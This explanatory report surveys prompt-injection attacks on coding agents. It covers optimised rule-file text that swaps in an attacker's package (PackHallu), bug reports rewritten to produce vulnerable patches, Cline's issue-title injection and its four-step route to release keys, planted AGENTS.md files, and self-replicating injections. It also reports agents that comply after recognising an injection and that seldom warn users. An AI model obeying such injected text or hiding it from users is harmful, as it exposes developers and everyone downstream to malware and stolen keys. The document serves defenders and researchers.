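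The most recent of these measurements uses injections that people had posted on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo collected 43 hidden attacks from issues and pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and replayed them against five current models acting as the targeted agents. Four models never complied, and the fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, complied with 19% of the attacks.

This replay tested whether the models would follow the text, not whether a real harness would have allowed the commands. The attacks also had fixed wording, so the four models that resisted all of them might still be hijacked by an attacker that adapts to them. Yin and colleagues' trained attacker model hijacked Luna in most of its attempts, though on different tasks.

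When Nakibly and Babo removed the HTML comments before the models read the text, Luna stopped complying as well. Removing comments is a simple defence against hidden instructions, but some projects use the same kind of comment to coordinate their own agents, and removing all of them would break those systems. It also wouldn't stop an attack written in visible text, such as 0DIN's set-up notes.

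## How can an injection make the system write harmful code?

An injection can also do harm without making the agent run a suspicious command. The agent finishes its task, but the code it delivers has a security weakness or depends on a package that an attacker controls. The harm comes after the developer tests and ships the program, perhaps on a company's server or a customer's computer.

An injection that makes an agent write harmful code avoids some of the protections around the agent. A sandbox restricts the agent's commands, but not the finished program when somebody runs it elsewhere. The harmful change also reaches the permission check as an ordinary request to edit a file. The harm can continue after the session ends, because deleting the injected text doesn't change code the agent has already written.

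### Why the tests still pass

Most software tests check that expected inputs give the expected results. Suppose an agent writes a page where customers look up their orders, but leaves out the check that an order belongs to the person asking. Every test in which customers look up their own orders will pass. The weakness shows only when someone enters another customer's order number, and the tests may not include that case.

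Agents make mistakes like this without any attacker. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, tested four models in three harnesses on 186 Python tasks that had separate tests for function and security. Depending on the model, 44–82% of the patches met the functional standard, but only 12–21% met the security standard. An insecure patch can look like an improvement. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes one that added a length check and renamed variables but kept the original call to the system's command line.

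An attacker can rewrite a genuine bug report so that an agent writes harmful code while fixing the bug. In *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) built SWExploit, a program that does this. The rewritten report still describes the real bug, but false supporting details lead the agent to add a branch of code that runs only on a particular input, which ordinary tests never supply.

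Depending on the agent and model, 71–91% of the patches that fixed the bug and passed the tests contained the weakness. But the agents fixed fewer than half of the bugs, so only about 8–39% of the rewritten reports led to a working but vulnerable patch. The models were from 2025 or earlier.

Asking a model to read the code is a poor substitute for security tests. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini revise its programs over five rounds of feedback. When the feedback came from a model reading the code, that model approved 16 percentage points more programs by the end, but hidden tests showed no improvement. When the feedback came from running attacks against the code, the share of programs that were both working and secure rose from 61% to 87%.

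### Earlier attacks on code completion

Researchers first tried these attacks on completion tools. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (2024) presents INSEC, an attack that puts a short comment above the line the tool is about to complete. A program changes the comment at random and keeps the versions that most often produce insecure code. The attack worked on GitHub Copilot, and the completed code usually still functioned correctly.

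INSEC's comment has to be in the file the developer is editing. *TPIA* (2024) instead hid text in places outsiders can write to, such as packages the project might use. Twelve tokens were enough for its attack to succeed up to 97.9% of the time on three open code models.

*XOXO* (2025) describes an attack called cross-origin context poisoning. The attacker edits shared code without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables, and an assistant that reads this code then leaves defensive checks out of the code it writes. Scanners that look for known bad patterns have trouble detecting this because a missing check may leave no pattern to match. The attack's success rate stayed above 87% even after the models were trained on examples of it.

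Later attacks targeted the packages that code depends on. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) planted documentation in a database that a model searched while writing code. For popular libraries such as Matplotlib, the model recommended the attacker's package more than half the time. The developer still had to install the package and run the code. A coding agent can do both itself, and it also chooses many of the files it reads.

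### PackHallu

PackHallu, which Wang and colleagues published in October 2026, applies package substitution to coding agents. The attacker adds a short text to a useful rule file and shares it where developers look for such files. The attacker also publishes a package that offers the same functions as a well-known one, plus hidden code. When an agent loads the rule file and needs the well-known package, the text leads it to import the attacker's package instead. The program can still work as expected, but the hidden code runs with it.

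Wang and colleagues call this a package hallucination attack, a confusing name because the agent is following an instruction. In accidental package hallucination, a model invents a package name without any attacker's help. In slopsquatting, someone then registers that name and waits for people to install the package.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found that 3.6–5.0% of package mentions by five recent models were invented. In 2024, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. A slopsquatter depends on names that models happen to invent, whereas PackHallu's attacker chooses the name. Slopsquatting also seems fairly rare so far. Within six months, people had registered about 1% of the invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

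In training data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the data used to train a model, which may then write bad code for any of its users. PackHallu, by contrast, doesn't change the model and affects only projects that load the rule file.

### How the search works

Let $v$ be the normal package and $m$ the attacker's. In the notation used earlier, the rule file is part of the context $x$, and the ideal injected text $p$ maximises

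$$J(p) = \Pr_{u}\big[\,M(u,\, x \oplus p)\ \text{imports } m \text{ in place of } v\,\big],$$

where $u$ ranges over coding tasks that would normally need $v$. The attacker can't measure $J$ directly, since they don't know which agent the developer uses or what the developer will ask for. PackHallu therefore searches with a surrogate agent, a stand-in that the attacker runs on practice tasks.

The injected text is easy to overlook among everything else the model reads. In one prompt that Wang and colleagues measured, it took up 139 of 13,826 tokens.

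Complete agent runs are also slow, so PackHallu prompts a single model to simulate a whole run in one response. It counts how often the attacker's package name appears anywhere in that response, including the reasoning and planned tool calls. This measure is crude because it might also count responses that name the package in order to reject it.

The same model writes the new candidates. It first critiques an existing text to identify what might make it fail, then proposes a strategy and writes several new versions. In one test, with the OpenCode harness and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removing the self-critique cut the success rate from 83.9% to 62.4%. Scoring only the final code lowered the rate slightly more.

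A full search took 24 to 30 hours on one or two workstation graphics cards, so the attack doesn't require a large budget. Wang and colleagues also optimised the text for only one package, NumPy, and reused it for other packages by changing the package name.

### Success rates by model

The experiments used three benchmarks, eight harnesses and 13 models, but not in every combination. All the agents ran without asking for approval. The substitute packages only printed a message. Wang and colleagues kept them on a private copy of PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

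The main tests used the open-source harness OpenHands, with the same model in the surrogate and the target. The table shows average results for five packages. "Imported" means that the agent's code imported the attacker's package, and "ran" means that the code also executed successfully and used the package. TAP is the tree search described earlier, adapted to this goal.

| Model | PackHallu, imported | PackHallu, ran | TAP, imported |
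|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 93.6% | 85.7% | 34.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | 92.3% | 86.9% | 32.8% |
| GLM4.7-Flash-30B | 84.0% | 74.9% | 75.7% |
| Devstral-Small-2-24B | 68.5% | 63.4% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58.1% | 27.6% | 33.3% |
| Average | 79.3% | 67.7% | 44.9% |

Wang and colleagues describe PackHallu as 5.29 times as successful as a set of hand-written tricks, which worked only 15% of the time. PackHallu is about 1.8 times as successful as TAP, and the two are fairly close on GLM4.7-Flash.

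Packages with more downloads were generally harder to replace, perhaps because the models had seen more examples of their correct use. The evidence for this is weak because it covers only five packages.

### Transfer to other agents

Wang and colleagues tested whether the text they had optimised on OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-30B also worked, unchanged, on other agents. The results are again averages over the five packages.

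| Harness | Model | Imported | Ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.5% | 90.1% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| OpenHands | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 35.3% | 16.0% |
| Cursor | Composer 2.5 | 88.2% | 86.6% |
| Cursor | Chosen by Cursor | 84.2% | 82.9% |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.2% | 43.1% |

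Within OpenHands, models that were better at coding tended to be more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues think this is because better models follow rule files more faithfully. The pattern is weak, however, and the researchers did not find it when comparing harnesses.

The NumPy results call for some caution because the paper reports a success rate of 24.7% in one table and 81.8% in two others for the same test on Qwen3-Coder-30B.

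The import rate depended heavily on the kind of task. Most of the tests involved writing a new, self-contained program. When agents had to restructure existing projects, the rate was only 18.6%, or eight of 43 tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger amount of surrounding code weakened the effect of the injected text. The existing code already imported the normal package, which may also have lowered the rate. Coding agents do much of their everyday work on existing projects, where the high rates in the tables probably overstate the risk.

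Claude Code resisted best, but it still followed the injected text in 60 of its 87 NumPy tasks. The attack succeeded in 27 of those. In the other 33, the agent first imported the attacker's package, found that it wasn't installed, and went back to NumPy instead of installing it. The missing package stopped more attacks than the agent's suspicion, which led it to refuse in 16 tasks. In three others, the agent recognised the injection in its reasoning but complied anyway.

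### Detectors

Wang and colleagues also tried five injection detectors on 100 ordinary rule files and 100 copies containing a PackHallu text.

| Detector | Malicious files missed | Ordinary files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100% | 3% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| PromptGuard | 46% | 5% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |
| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% |

PIShield arguably offers the best balance, but it would still raise many false alarms. If one in 100 rule files were malicious, only about one in 15 of the files it flagged would be malicious. Rule files are hard for these detectors because even harmless ones consist of instructions to an agent. Checking the packages that the finished code imports avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the rule file's wording.

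### Agents copy vulnerabilities without an attacker

Agents can also reproduce weaknesses from the surrounding code when no attacker has planted anything. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20 tasks from five real C and C++ projects. In each task, the agent had to fill in missing code at the site of a known memory-safety bug, a type of bug that can let an attacker crash or take over a program.

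Every task came in two versions with identical instructions. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and less secure in the other. A result counted as secure if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the bug no longer did.

Across five models, the share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version, and the drop ranged from 25 to 49 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. The gap was only 7.8 points when agents wrote a new web application next to unrelated ones. Unlike the agents working in C and C++, those agents didn't need the existing code to do their task.

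Instructions changed the size of the C/C++ gap but didn't close it. Telling agents to follow the project's style widened it to 39–55 points. The gap was 11–32 points when agents were warned about existing bugs or given a general reminder about security.

When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the bug about 70% of the time. In about three-quarters of cases, they also said they had followed similar code elsewhere. An agent's account of its own reasons isn't reliable evidence, but the paired tasks point to the same cause. When they weren't asked for a review, the agents rarely warned the user. Three of the five models never did so in their final messages, and the highest rate for any model was 11.8%.

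### What an attacker could gain by planting examples

Sun and colleagues did not study deliberate attacks, though they note that planted code would exploit the same mechanism. The 35.4-point gap doesn't measure how often such an attack would succeed. The researchers could rewrite all the relevant code in a project, while an outsider might get only one bad example accepted among many good ones, and in the web tasks the effect grew with the number of examples. The planted weakness also has to be relevant to the code the agent writes later, since unrelated weaknesses made little difference.

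An accepted example could still be useful to an attacker because each copy can serve as a model for the next, and fixing the original leaves the copies in place. Sun and colleagues tested only one step, so it is unknown how far a weakness would spread this way.

The attacker may not need to plant a vulnerable line. In *NameTrap*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed only the names of functions and variables in unfinished Python files. The new names implied, for instance, that some data came from a trusted source, which made an unsafe way of handling it seem normal. This stretches the definition of prompt injection, because the files contain no instructions.

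When agents completed the renamed files using the same model in six harnesses, they wrote the intended weakness in 22.5–56.0% of attempts. XOXO succeeded in 2.1% of attempts on the same targets. The chosen names produced the weakness 31% of the time on average and random names about 12%, so part of the effect came from disturbing the original names. The rates cover only files for which a search had already found names that worked in a trial run.

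In a wider test, adding a security reminder to the request lowered the attacks' average success rate only from 22.3% to 19.2%. Seven scanners found none of the intended weaknesses in the renamed files, because the agent hadn't yet written the code that would contain them. Chang and colleagues counted successes by running two of the same scanners on the finished code, so a developer who did the same would have caught every attack the study counted.

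Asking for insecure code in a rule file had much less effect. For *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) wrote rule files that presented defensive checks as bad engineering, and tested them on 36 C and C++ tasks with Claude Code and with two models in OpenCode. The share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent direction. Each agent tried each task only once per rule file, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

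The contrast with PackHallu may come from the goal as well as the wording. An agent can apply a precise instruction to replace one named package whenever that package comes up, but to "leave out unnecessary checks" it must judge each time which checks are unnecessary. Santos de Moura and colleagues also didn't use an automated search to improve their text, so a stronger version of the attack remains untested.

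Claude Code named the rule file in about two-thirds of its final messages, which at least gives a reviewer a reason to open it. The OpenCode agents mostly mentioned the file only in their reasoning. They called it an attack in 18 sessions, but named it in the final message in only four of those.

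## Which attacks on real software projects are documented?

Most of the attacks described so far were experiments in which researchers chose the target and could see everything the agent did. Evidence about attacks on real projects is weaker, because attackers delete their traces and many of the companies that report attacks also sell protection against them.

The evidence for these attacks varies in strength. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers show that an attack works on their own copy or account. In an attempt in the wild, someone aims injected text at other people's agents, but there is no evidence that any agent obeyed it. In a successful attack in the wild, someone else's agent obeyed the text and the attacker gained something.

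If an attack would still work with the model ignoring every instruction in the outside text it reads, the attack isn't prompt injection, even if the target is an AI product. The table lists only cases that involve injection.

| Case | Evidence | Automated part | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, January–February 2026 | Very probable success in the wild | The agent that read new issues, and the nightly release | Stealing release keys |
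| Planted AGENTS.md, October 2026 | An agent obeyed in the wild, but monitoring software blocked the install | Loading the file | Installing malware |
| hackerbot-claw, February 2026 | Failed attempt in the wild | Probably the search for targets, perhaps the writing too | Changing a project and faking its approval |
| 531 websites, December 2026 | Attempt in the wild | Probably publishing the same text on every site | Copying projects' histories |
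| Rule files written by a worm | Attempt in the wild | Spreading the worm and writing the files | Running a hidden program |
| Comment and Control, April 2026 | Laboratory demonstration | The agents that handled issues and comments | Stealing keys |
| claude-code-action, June 2026 | Laboratory demonstration, with related attacks in the wild | The agent that handled issues | Taking over projects |
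| Codex release, November 2026 | Laboratory demonstration | The agent that labelled issues, and the build pipeline | Altering the next release |

### Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as an editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an automated job that started Claude Code to investigate and reply to each new issue on Cline's GitHub page. The job pasted the issue's title into Claude's prompt, accepted issues from anybody with a GitHub account, and let Claude run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* acknowledges that this effectively let any GitHub user run commands on the machine that ran the job.

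The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within days. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes tests on a copy of the project in which Claude Opus 4.5 followed instructions in an issue title every time, though Khan doesn't give the number of attempts.

The job had little worth stealing. It could read the project's files and write replies, and the only key within direct reach was the one for Cline's Anthropic account. But it shared a cache with another job, which published a test version of Cline every night. A cache stores files that automated jobs reuse to avoid downloading them again. Khan's route to the release keys had four steps:

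1. An issue title gets Claude to install a package, and the package's installer runs the attacker's code.
2. That code fills the cache until GitHub deletes the genuine files.
3. The code then stores altered files where the nightly release job will look for them.
4. The release job loads the altered files, which run more of the attacker's code and copy the keys for publishing Cline.

Only the first step uses prompt injection. The others exploit known weaknesses in build pipelines, and Khan had already published a tool that automates the cache attack. An attacker could also use the stolen keys to publish Cline's main version, because the nightly and main versions shared a publisher account on the editor marketplaces and a package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software.

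Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, tried to reach Cline three more times, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys. The next day, an anonymous sender told Khan they had working keys for Cline, and Khan passed this on. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old keys, but it had deleted the wrong npm key and left the exposed one active.

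On 17 February, somebody used that key to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. StepSecurity, a company that monitors software releases, flagged it 14 minutes later because it hadn't come through Cline's usual build pipeline (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). It remained the current version for about eight hours, until Cline published a clean version and revoked the key. The attack didn't affect the editor extensions.

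#### What the release installed, and how many people downloaded it

The attacker changed only the version number and the installation steps. The new step installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's computer with wide access to files and commands.

Cline describes the addition as benign, but OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the release as malicious code. Likhith warns that OpenClaw could give an attacker lasting access, since it can run in the background, read stored keys and execute commands. But The Hacker News reported that Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs rated the impact as low because the installation didn't start OpenClaw's background service. Likhith also mentions a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, though it probably didn't matter here because the release installed the latest version.

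Both labels are defensible. Somebody installed software on other people's machines without permission, but the software seems to have done nothing once installed. Cline says nobody accessed or stole user data.

The figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from StepSecurity. The Hacker News cites the same figure, so both reports rely on one measurement. The number of affected developers was probably lower, since one person can download a package several times and automated build servers download packages too. Microsoft's security researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which confirms that the release reached real machines but doesn't show how many.

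#### How firmly the theft is tied to the injection

The best evidence is in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January. An account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation had opened it on Cline's real project. The issue's title closely followed the wording of Khan's tests, which had been visible for weeks in Khan's public copy of the project. It directed Claude to a package whose installer fetched a script from the same account. About five minutes after opening the issue, the account closed it and changed the title to "user error".

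Later events fit this explanation. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release jobs failed in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of Khan's cache tool. The anonymous email and the unauthorised release came after that. The release used a key that the nightly jobs could access.

The attacker very probably got in through prompt injection, but this conclusion rests on timing and matching traces. The attacker's script is gone, and none of these accounts includes a log of Claude following the instructions in that title or of the key leaving Cline's systems. Khan calls the issue-sorting job the "most obvious path" but says it is unclear whether the attacker started there. Different people could have opened the issue and published the release, although Bargury attributes both to the same account with high confidence.

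Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter giving a demonstration. The same account had recently tested a different attack on a project that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters, and a thief probably wouldn't have chosen to install OpenClaw.

The attacker copied a static text that a person had written, so they didn't need a model to write the attack text. Cline's automation carried out much of the rest of the attack by passing the text to an agent and running a release every night.

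### A planted rule file in a Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security, which monitors coding agents on its customers' computers, reported stopping an agent from installing a known malicious npm package. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable* traces the agent's request to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes. Near the end, it presented installing the package as part of setting up tools before the user's task, according to *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code*, a news article from the same month.

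If the report is accurate, an attacker used text to steer a real user's agent, and only a safeguard outside the model stopped the malware. In Forever's own tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in over 90% of attempts, and a similar file hijacked Claude Code.

Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's machine. Forever suspects a website, because a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without asking and choose the file's name and contents. Forever's researchers built such a page and showed that the whole attack could work. The explanation is plausible, but David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, rightly treats it as unproven.

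Forever also says the attack doesn't require anyone to make a mistake, though someone does have to start an agent in the Downloads folder. This seems to be common. About half of Forever's customers do it, and Claude Code alone accounted for more than 1,300 such sessions. David advises against ever starting an agent there or in any other folder the user doesn't control.

According to Forever, OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because coding agents are supposed to follow AGENTS.md. That seems too pessimistic, because a harness could ask the user before it loads a rule file from a folder that websites can write to.

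The evidence for this case is weaker than for Cline because it comes from one company with a product to sell, and outsiders can't check what happened on the customer's machine.

### hackerbot-claw

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked the build pipelines of at least seven public projects. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma's report for StepSecurity, *hackerbot-claw* (2026), gives the number of successful attacks as "at least 4" in one place, "at least 6" in another and five in the summary. The results for each project explain most of the difference.

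| Project | Way in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a list of programming resources | The pipeline ran code from a stranger's proposed change | Confirmed, with a key stolen |
| Akri, a cloud-computing project | The same | Confirmed |
| Trivy, a security scanner | The same | Confirmed, with a key stolen and the project taken over |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | The pipeline ran a command hidden in a branch name | Likely |
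| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | The pipeline ran a command hidden in a file name | Likely |
| RustPython, a version of the Python language | The pipeline ran a command hidden in a branch name | Partial: the command started, but the main program never ran |
| ambient-code's platform | Prompt injection | Claude refused |

The three confirmed successes and two likely ones make five, or six with RustPython. The figure of four probably dates from before Sharma knew what had happened to Trivy, since the post includes later updates on that attack.

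In six of the seven cases, the attack didn't depend on manipulating a model. Three pipelines ran code from an outsider with the project's own privileges. The other three inserted a branch or file name into a command, and part of the name ran as a command too. Programmers know how to prevent this mistake, which also allows SQL injection.

The attack on Trivy did the most damage. Nineteen minutes after the pipeline ran the attacker's code, somebody used the stolen key to alter the project directly. They then made the project private, deleted years of releases, and published a suspicious file for Trivy's editor extension. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, removed the vulnerable pipeline job and the suspicious file, and restored public access.

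A prompt injection targeted an automated code reviewer on the ambient-code project. The attacker proposed a change that replaced the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions to edit the README, save the edit to the project and post a false approval. The project had set up its pipeline to run for any GitHub user and to load CLAUDE.md from the proposed change. The reviewer's model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised the injection, refused to follow it and warned the maintainers. The attacker tried again with text that resembled ordinary review guidelines, and Claude refused to follow that too.

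Sharma concludes that Claude's detection was the only defence that worked in the whole campaign. But Sharma also notes that the harness would have stopped much of this attack anyway, because it let Claude run only a few commands for reading and commenting. If Claude had obeyed, it could have posted the false approval, but it couldn't have edited the README or saved anything to the project.

It isn't clear how much of the campaign ran without a person. The claim that it was autonomous comes from the account's own description. The account made six attempts on awesome-go over 18 hours and changed its approach as it went, which fits that claim, but a person with a few scripts could have done the same. Both injections aimed at Claude failed. If the account's description is true, a language model probably wrote the injected text and revised it between attempts, which would make this the only attack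 in the table where the attacker automated writing the injection as well as delivering it.

Attackers can also automate this sort of campaign without a language model. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises an investigation of one such campaign by the security company Radware. On 1 September 2026, somebody posted at least 83 issues, comments and proposed changes to 61 projects, most of them within 43 minutes. Each post hid a command in an HTML comment, but the command could run only if a pipeline pasted the post's text into one of its own commands. Radware found evidence that this happened in two cases.

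### Injections spread in bulk

Attackers have also started building prompt injection into tools that spread it automatically. The security company Tenable describes a worm (malware that copies itself from one system to another) that writes instructions for AI assistants into developers' rule files. The instructions tell the assistant to run a program at the start of each session without mentioning it to the user. For Cursor, the worm also sets the rule to apply to every conversation and every file.

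The worm must already be running on the machine to do this, so it doesn't rely on injection to get in, but the injected rule gives it another way to restart. The request for secrecy is new, because an ordinary start-up script has no assistant that might tell the user. The attack's success probably depends on the agent, since rule files hijacked Codex far more often than Claude Code in *AutoRedClaw*'s tests.

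A second campaign relies on agents finding its files on the web. According to Abbi Labs' *Breakdown*, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on 5 December 2026 that 531 web domains were serving an identical text file for coding agents. The file is written as a skill for backing up projects. It contains instructions to send the project's whole saved history to an unfamiliar server, along with safety advice that makes the file look responsible. Nearly all the sites with a recorded IP address are in two neighbouring address ranges at one hosting provider, so one operator probably runs them all.

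Unit 42 hasn't connected to the server and doesn't know whether any agent followed the instructions, so the number of domains is weak evidence of the number of victims. A project's history can be more sensitive than its current files, because it may still contain passwords that developers added by mistake and later removed.

Neither campaign shows signs of the searches or trained attacker models that researchers use. The websites all show the same text, and their operator seems to rely on the number of sites instead of improving the wording.

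### Demonstrations on widely used products

Researchers have found weaknesses like Cline's in agents from several large companies. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called Comment and Control, developed with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, which read issues, comments or proposed changes on GitHub.

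ThreatCluster's copy of Guan's post describes how the attack worked on Google's agent. Guan opened an issue with an injection in the title and followed it with stronger injections. The agent then posted its own access key publicly on GitHub, so an attacker wouldn't need a server to collect it. Google paid a $1,337 reward for the report.

Guan got past all three additional safeguards that GitHub had used to protect its agent: a filter on the settings the agent could see, a scan for secrets, and a restriction on network connections.

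In June 2026, the security researcher RyotaK disclosed a flaw in claude-code-action, Anthropic's software for running Claude Code in GitHub's build pipelines. Cline had used the same software for its issue-sorting agent. According to The Hacker News (2026), an attacker could take over a vulnerable public project with a single issue. Anthropic's own project for claude-code-action used the vulnerable set-up, so an attacker could have altered the software and reached the projects that depended on it.

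RyotaK had told Anthropic about the flaw in January. Anthropic fixed the central problem within four days and strengthened the software further during the spring. Version 1.0.94 contains the fixes. Anthropic rated the issues 7.8 out of 10 on a standard severity scale.

RyotaK's attack was a demonstration, but *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reports that attackers had already exploited variants of the misconfigurations it describes. The Cline attack may be one of these cases, since Cline had also let any GitHub user trigger an agent with broad powers.

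The pattern appeared again at OpenAI in November. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, demonstrated a route from a public issue towards the npm package for Codex. It started with an injection against the agent that labelled new issues. As at Cline, the next goal was to poison a cache and so reach the release. The main difference was that Worty and Madder first had to break out of a sandbox, which made the attack harder but didn't keep the agent that read strangers' text away from the release pipeline.

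### Attacks that involve no persuasion

Two other attacks on coding agents in autumn 2026 don't count as prompt injection. The first, Plugin4Shell, affected plugins for Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Users can pin a plugin to one exact version, identified by a fingerprint of its contents, so later changes by the plugin's owner shouldn't reach them. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw that let the owner replace a pinned plugin with malicious code without the user clicking on anything.

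The harness failed to enforce the pin, and the model wasn't involved. An attacker could put injected instructions in the replacement plugin, but wouldn't need to, because a plugin can contain code that runs directly.

The second was a fake Claude Code extension that appeared briefly in Cursor's marketplace in late October. It installed a backdoor that let the attacker log in to developers' computers remotely, according to *The Downloads Folder as an Agent Kill Chain* (Trent, 2026). The extension used Claude Code's name to win developers' trust, but its malicious code ran like any other program, so a fake spreadsheet extension could have done the same.

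Trent presents the fake extension and Forever's planted AGENTS.md as parts of one practical attack chain, while acknowledging that the incidents were unrelated. Trent also says both succeeded, although Forever reports blocking the malware before it ran. The two attacks also need different fixes. A model that ignored the planted AGENTS.md would have stopped that attack, but training could not have stopped the extension, which didn't need a model to read anything.

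## How far can one compromise spread, and what does it cost a business?

A hijacked coding agent can harm people who have never used it. If the agent can access the keys for publishing a program, an attacker can alter the next release and so affect everyone who installs it. The Cline attack very probably spread this way. Injected text can also spread by itself if each agent that reads it copies it into an email, file or code comment that another agent will read. This has worked in experiments, but researchers who looked for it in real use found only failed attempts.

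### Spread through a release

When an attacker publishes an altered release, only the first agent has to follow injected text. Ordinary installations and updates then spread the release, and the number of victims depends on how many people install it before somebody withdraws it.

People downloaded the unauthorised Cline release about 4,000 times in about eight hours, or about 500 times an hour. If downloads came at a steady rate, withdrawing the release after 14 minutes, when StepSecurity flagged it, would have limited the total to about 120. Withdrawal doesn't remove copies already installed, so the company also has to contact the people who installed it.

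Compromising a developer tool is particularly harmful because many of its users hold keys for publishing their own software. If an altered tool stole those keys, the attacker could alter the releases of its users' projects, and then the projects of people who use those releases.

### Text that copies itself

For a self-copying injection, the goal $g$ also includes getting the injected text $p$ into something that becomes part of another agent's context $x$.

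The best-known early experiment is Morris II, which Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi published in 2024. Its name refers to the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in 1988. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the target as an email assistant that stored incoming messages and looked up relevant ones when writing new emails. The injected text combined a jailbreak, an instruction to reproduce the text, and a harmful task, such as adding private details from the victim's messages.

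The test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five of the generated messages compromised a new assistant. The recipient didn't have to click on anything, but the assistant had to store, retrieve and process the message automatically. The experiment showed that such a worm was feasible in a controlled system.

Later demonstrations moved closer to coding agents. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes one called AgentHopper, in which injections spread between coding assistants through git repositories, the folders where developers keep a project and its history. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports an attack that took lasting control of agents and spread over several steps. The worm in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) spread between different agent products through the files that agents keep between sessions.

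OpenAI found self-copying injections while attacking its own models, and published the finding on 25 September 2026 in the post *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI had given its attacker models the added objective of making the target repeat the injection somewhere public.

In the simplest case, a user asked an assistant to answer an email and arrange a training session. The email contained a formatting rule that replies must quote the whole message, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The assistant followed the rule, so its reply carried the same rule to the recipient.

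*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes a fake system warning that led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. Another attack used a fake note about the agent's earlier work to get it to remove a security scan from a build script. A third led an agent through a series of Slack messages, each pointing to the next, until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

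Headlines credited these attacks to GPT-Red, the attacker model that OpenAI trained by self-play, but CBINEWS reports that other models found them. A smaller model trained in the same style found the email and file attacks against another model of its own size. GPT-5.5, running in the Codex harness, found the Slack attack, and the target was also GPT-5.5. If this account is right, the Slack attack, the most elaborate of the three, didn't need a specially trained attacker.

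All of this happened with simulated tools, and OpenAI saw no effects outside its training and testing. As Cross points out, OpenAI's published examples show one agent copying the text once, not a chain of agents. They prove that a model can be made to pass an injection on, but they don't show how far it would spread.

### When copying grows and when it dies out

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, $R$, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. The same idea works for self-copying text. If $n$ agents read each copy, and each of them makes one new copy with probability $q$, then

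$$R = nq.$$

Suppose 20 agents read each copy and 4% of them copy it. Then $R = 0.8$. One planted copy leads on average to 0.8 new copies, those lead to 0.64, and so on, until the text dies out. The total, including the original, averages

$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.8} = 5.$$

If each copy reaches 20 new readers and 10% of them copy the text, $R = 2$. The average number of new copies is 2 in the first round, 4 in the second and 1,024 in the tenth. These inputs are invented, and real growth would slow once the text started reaching agents that had already read it.

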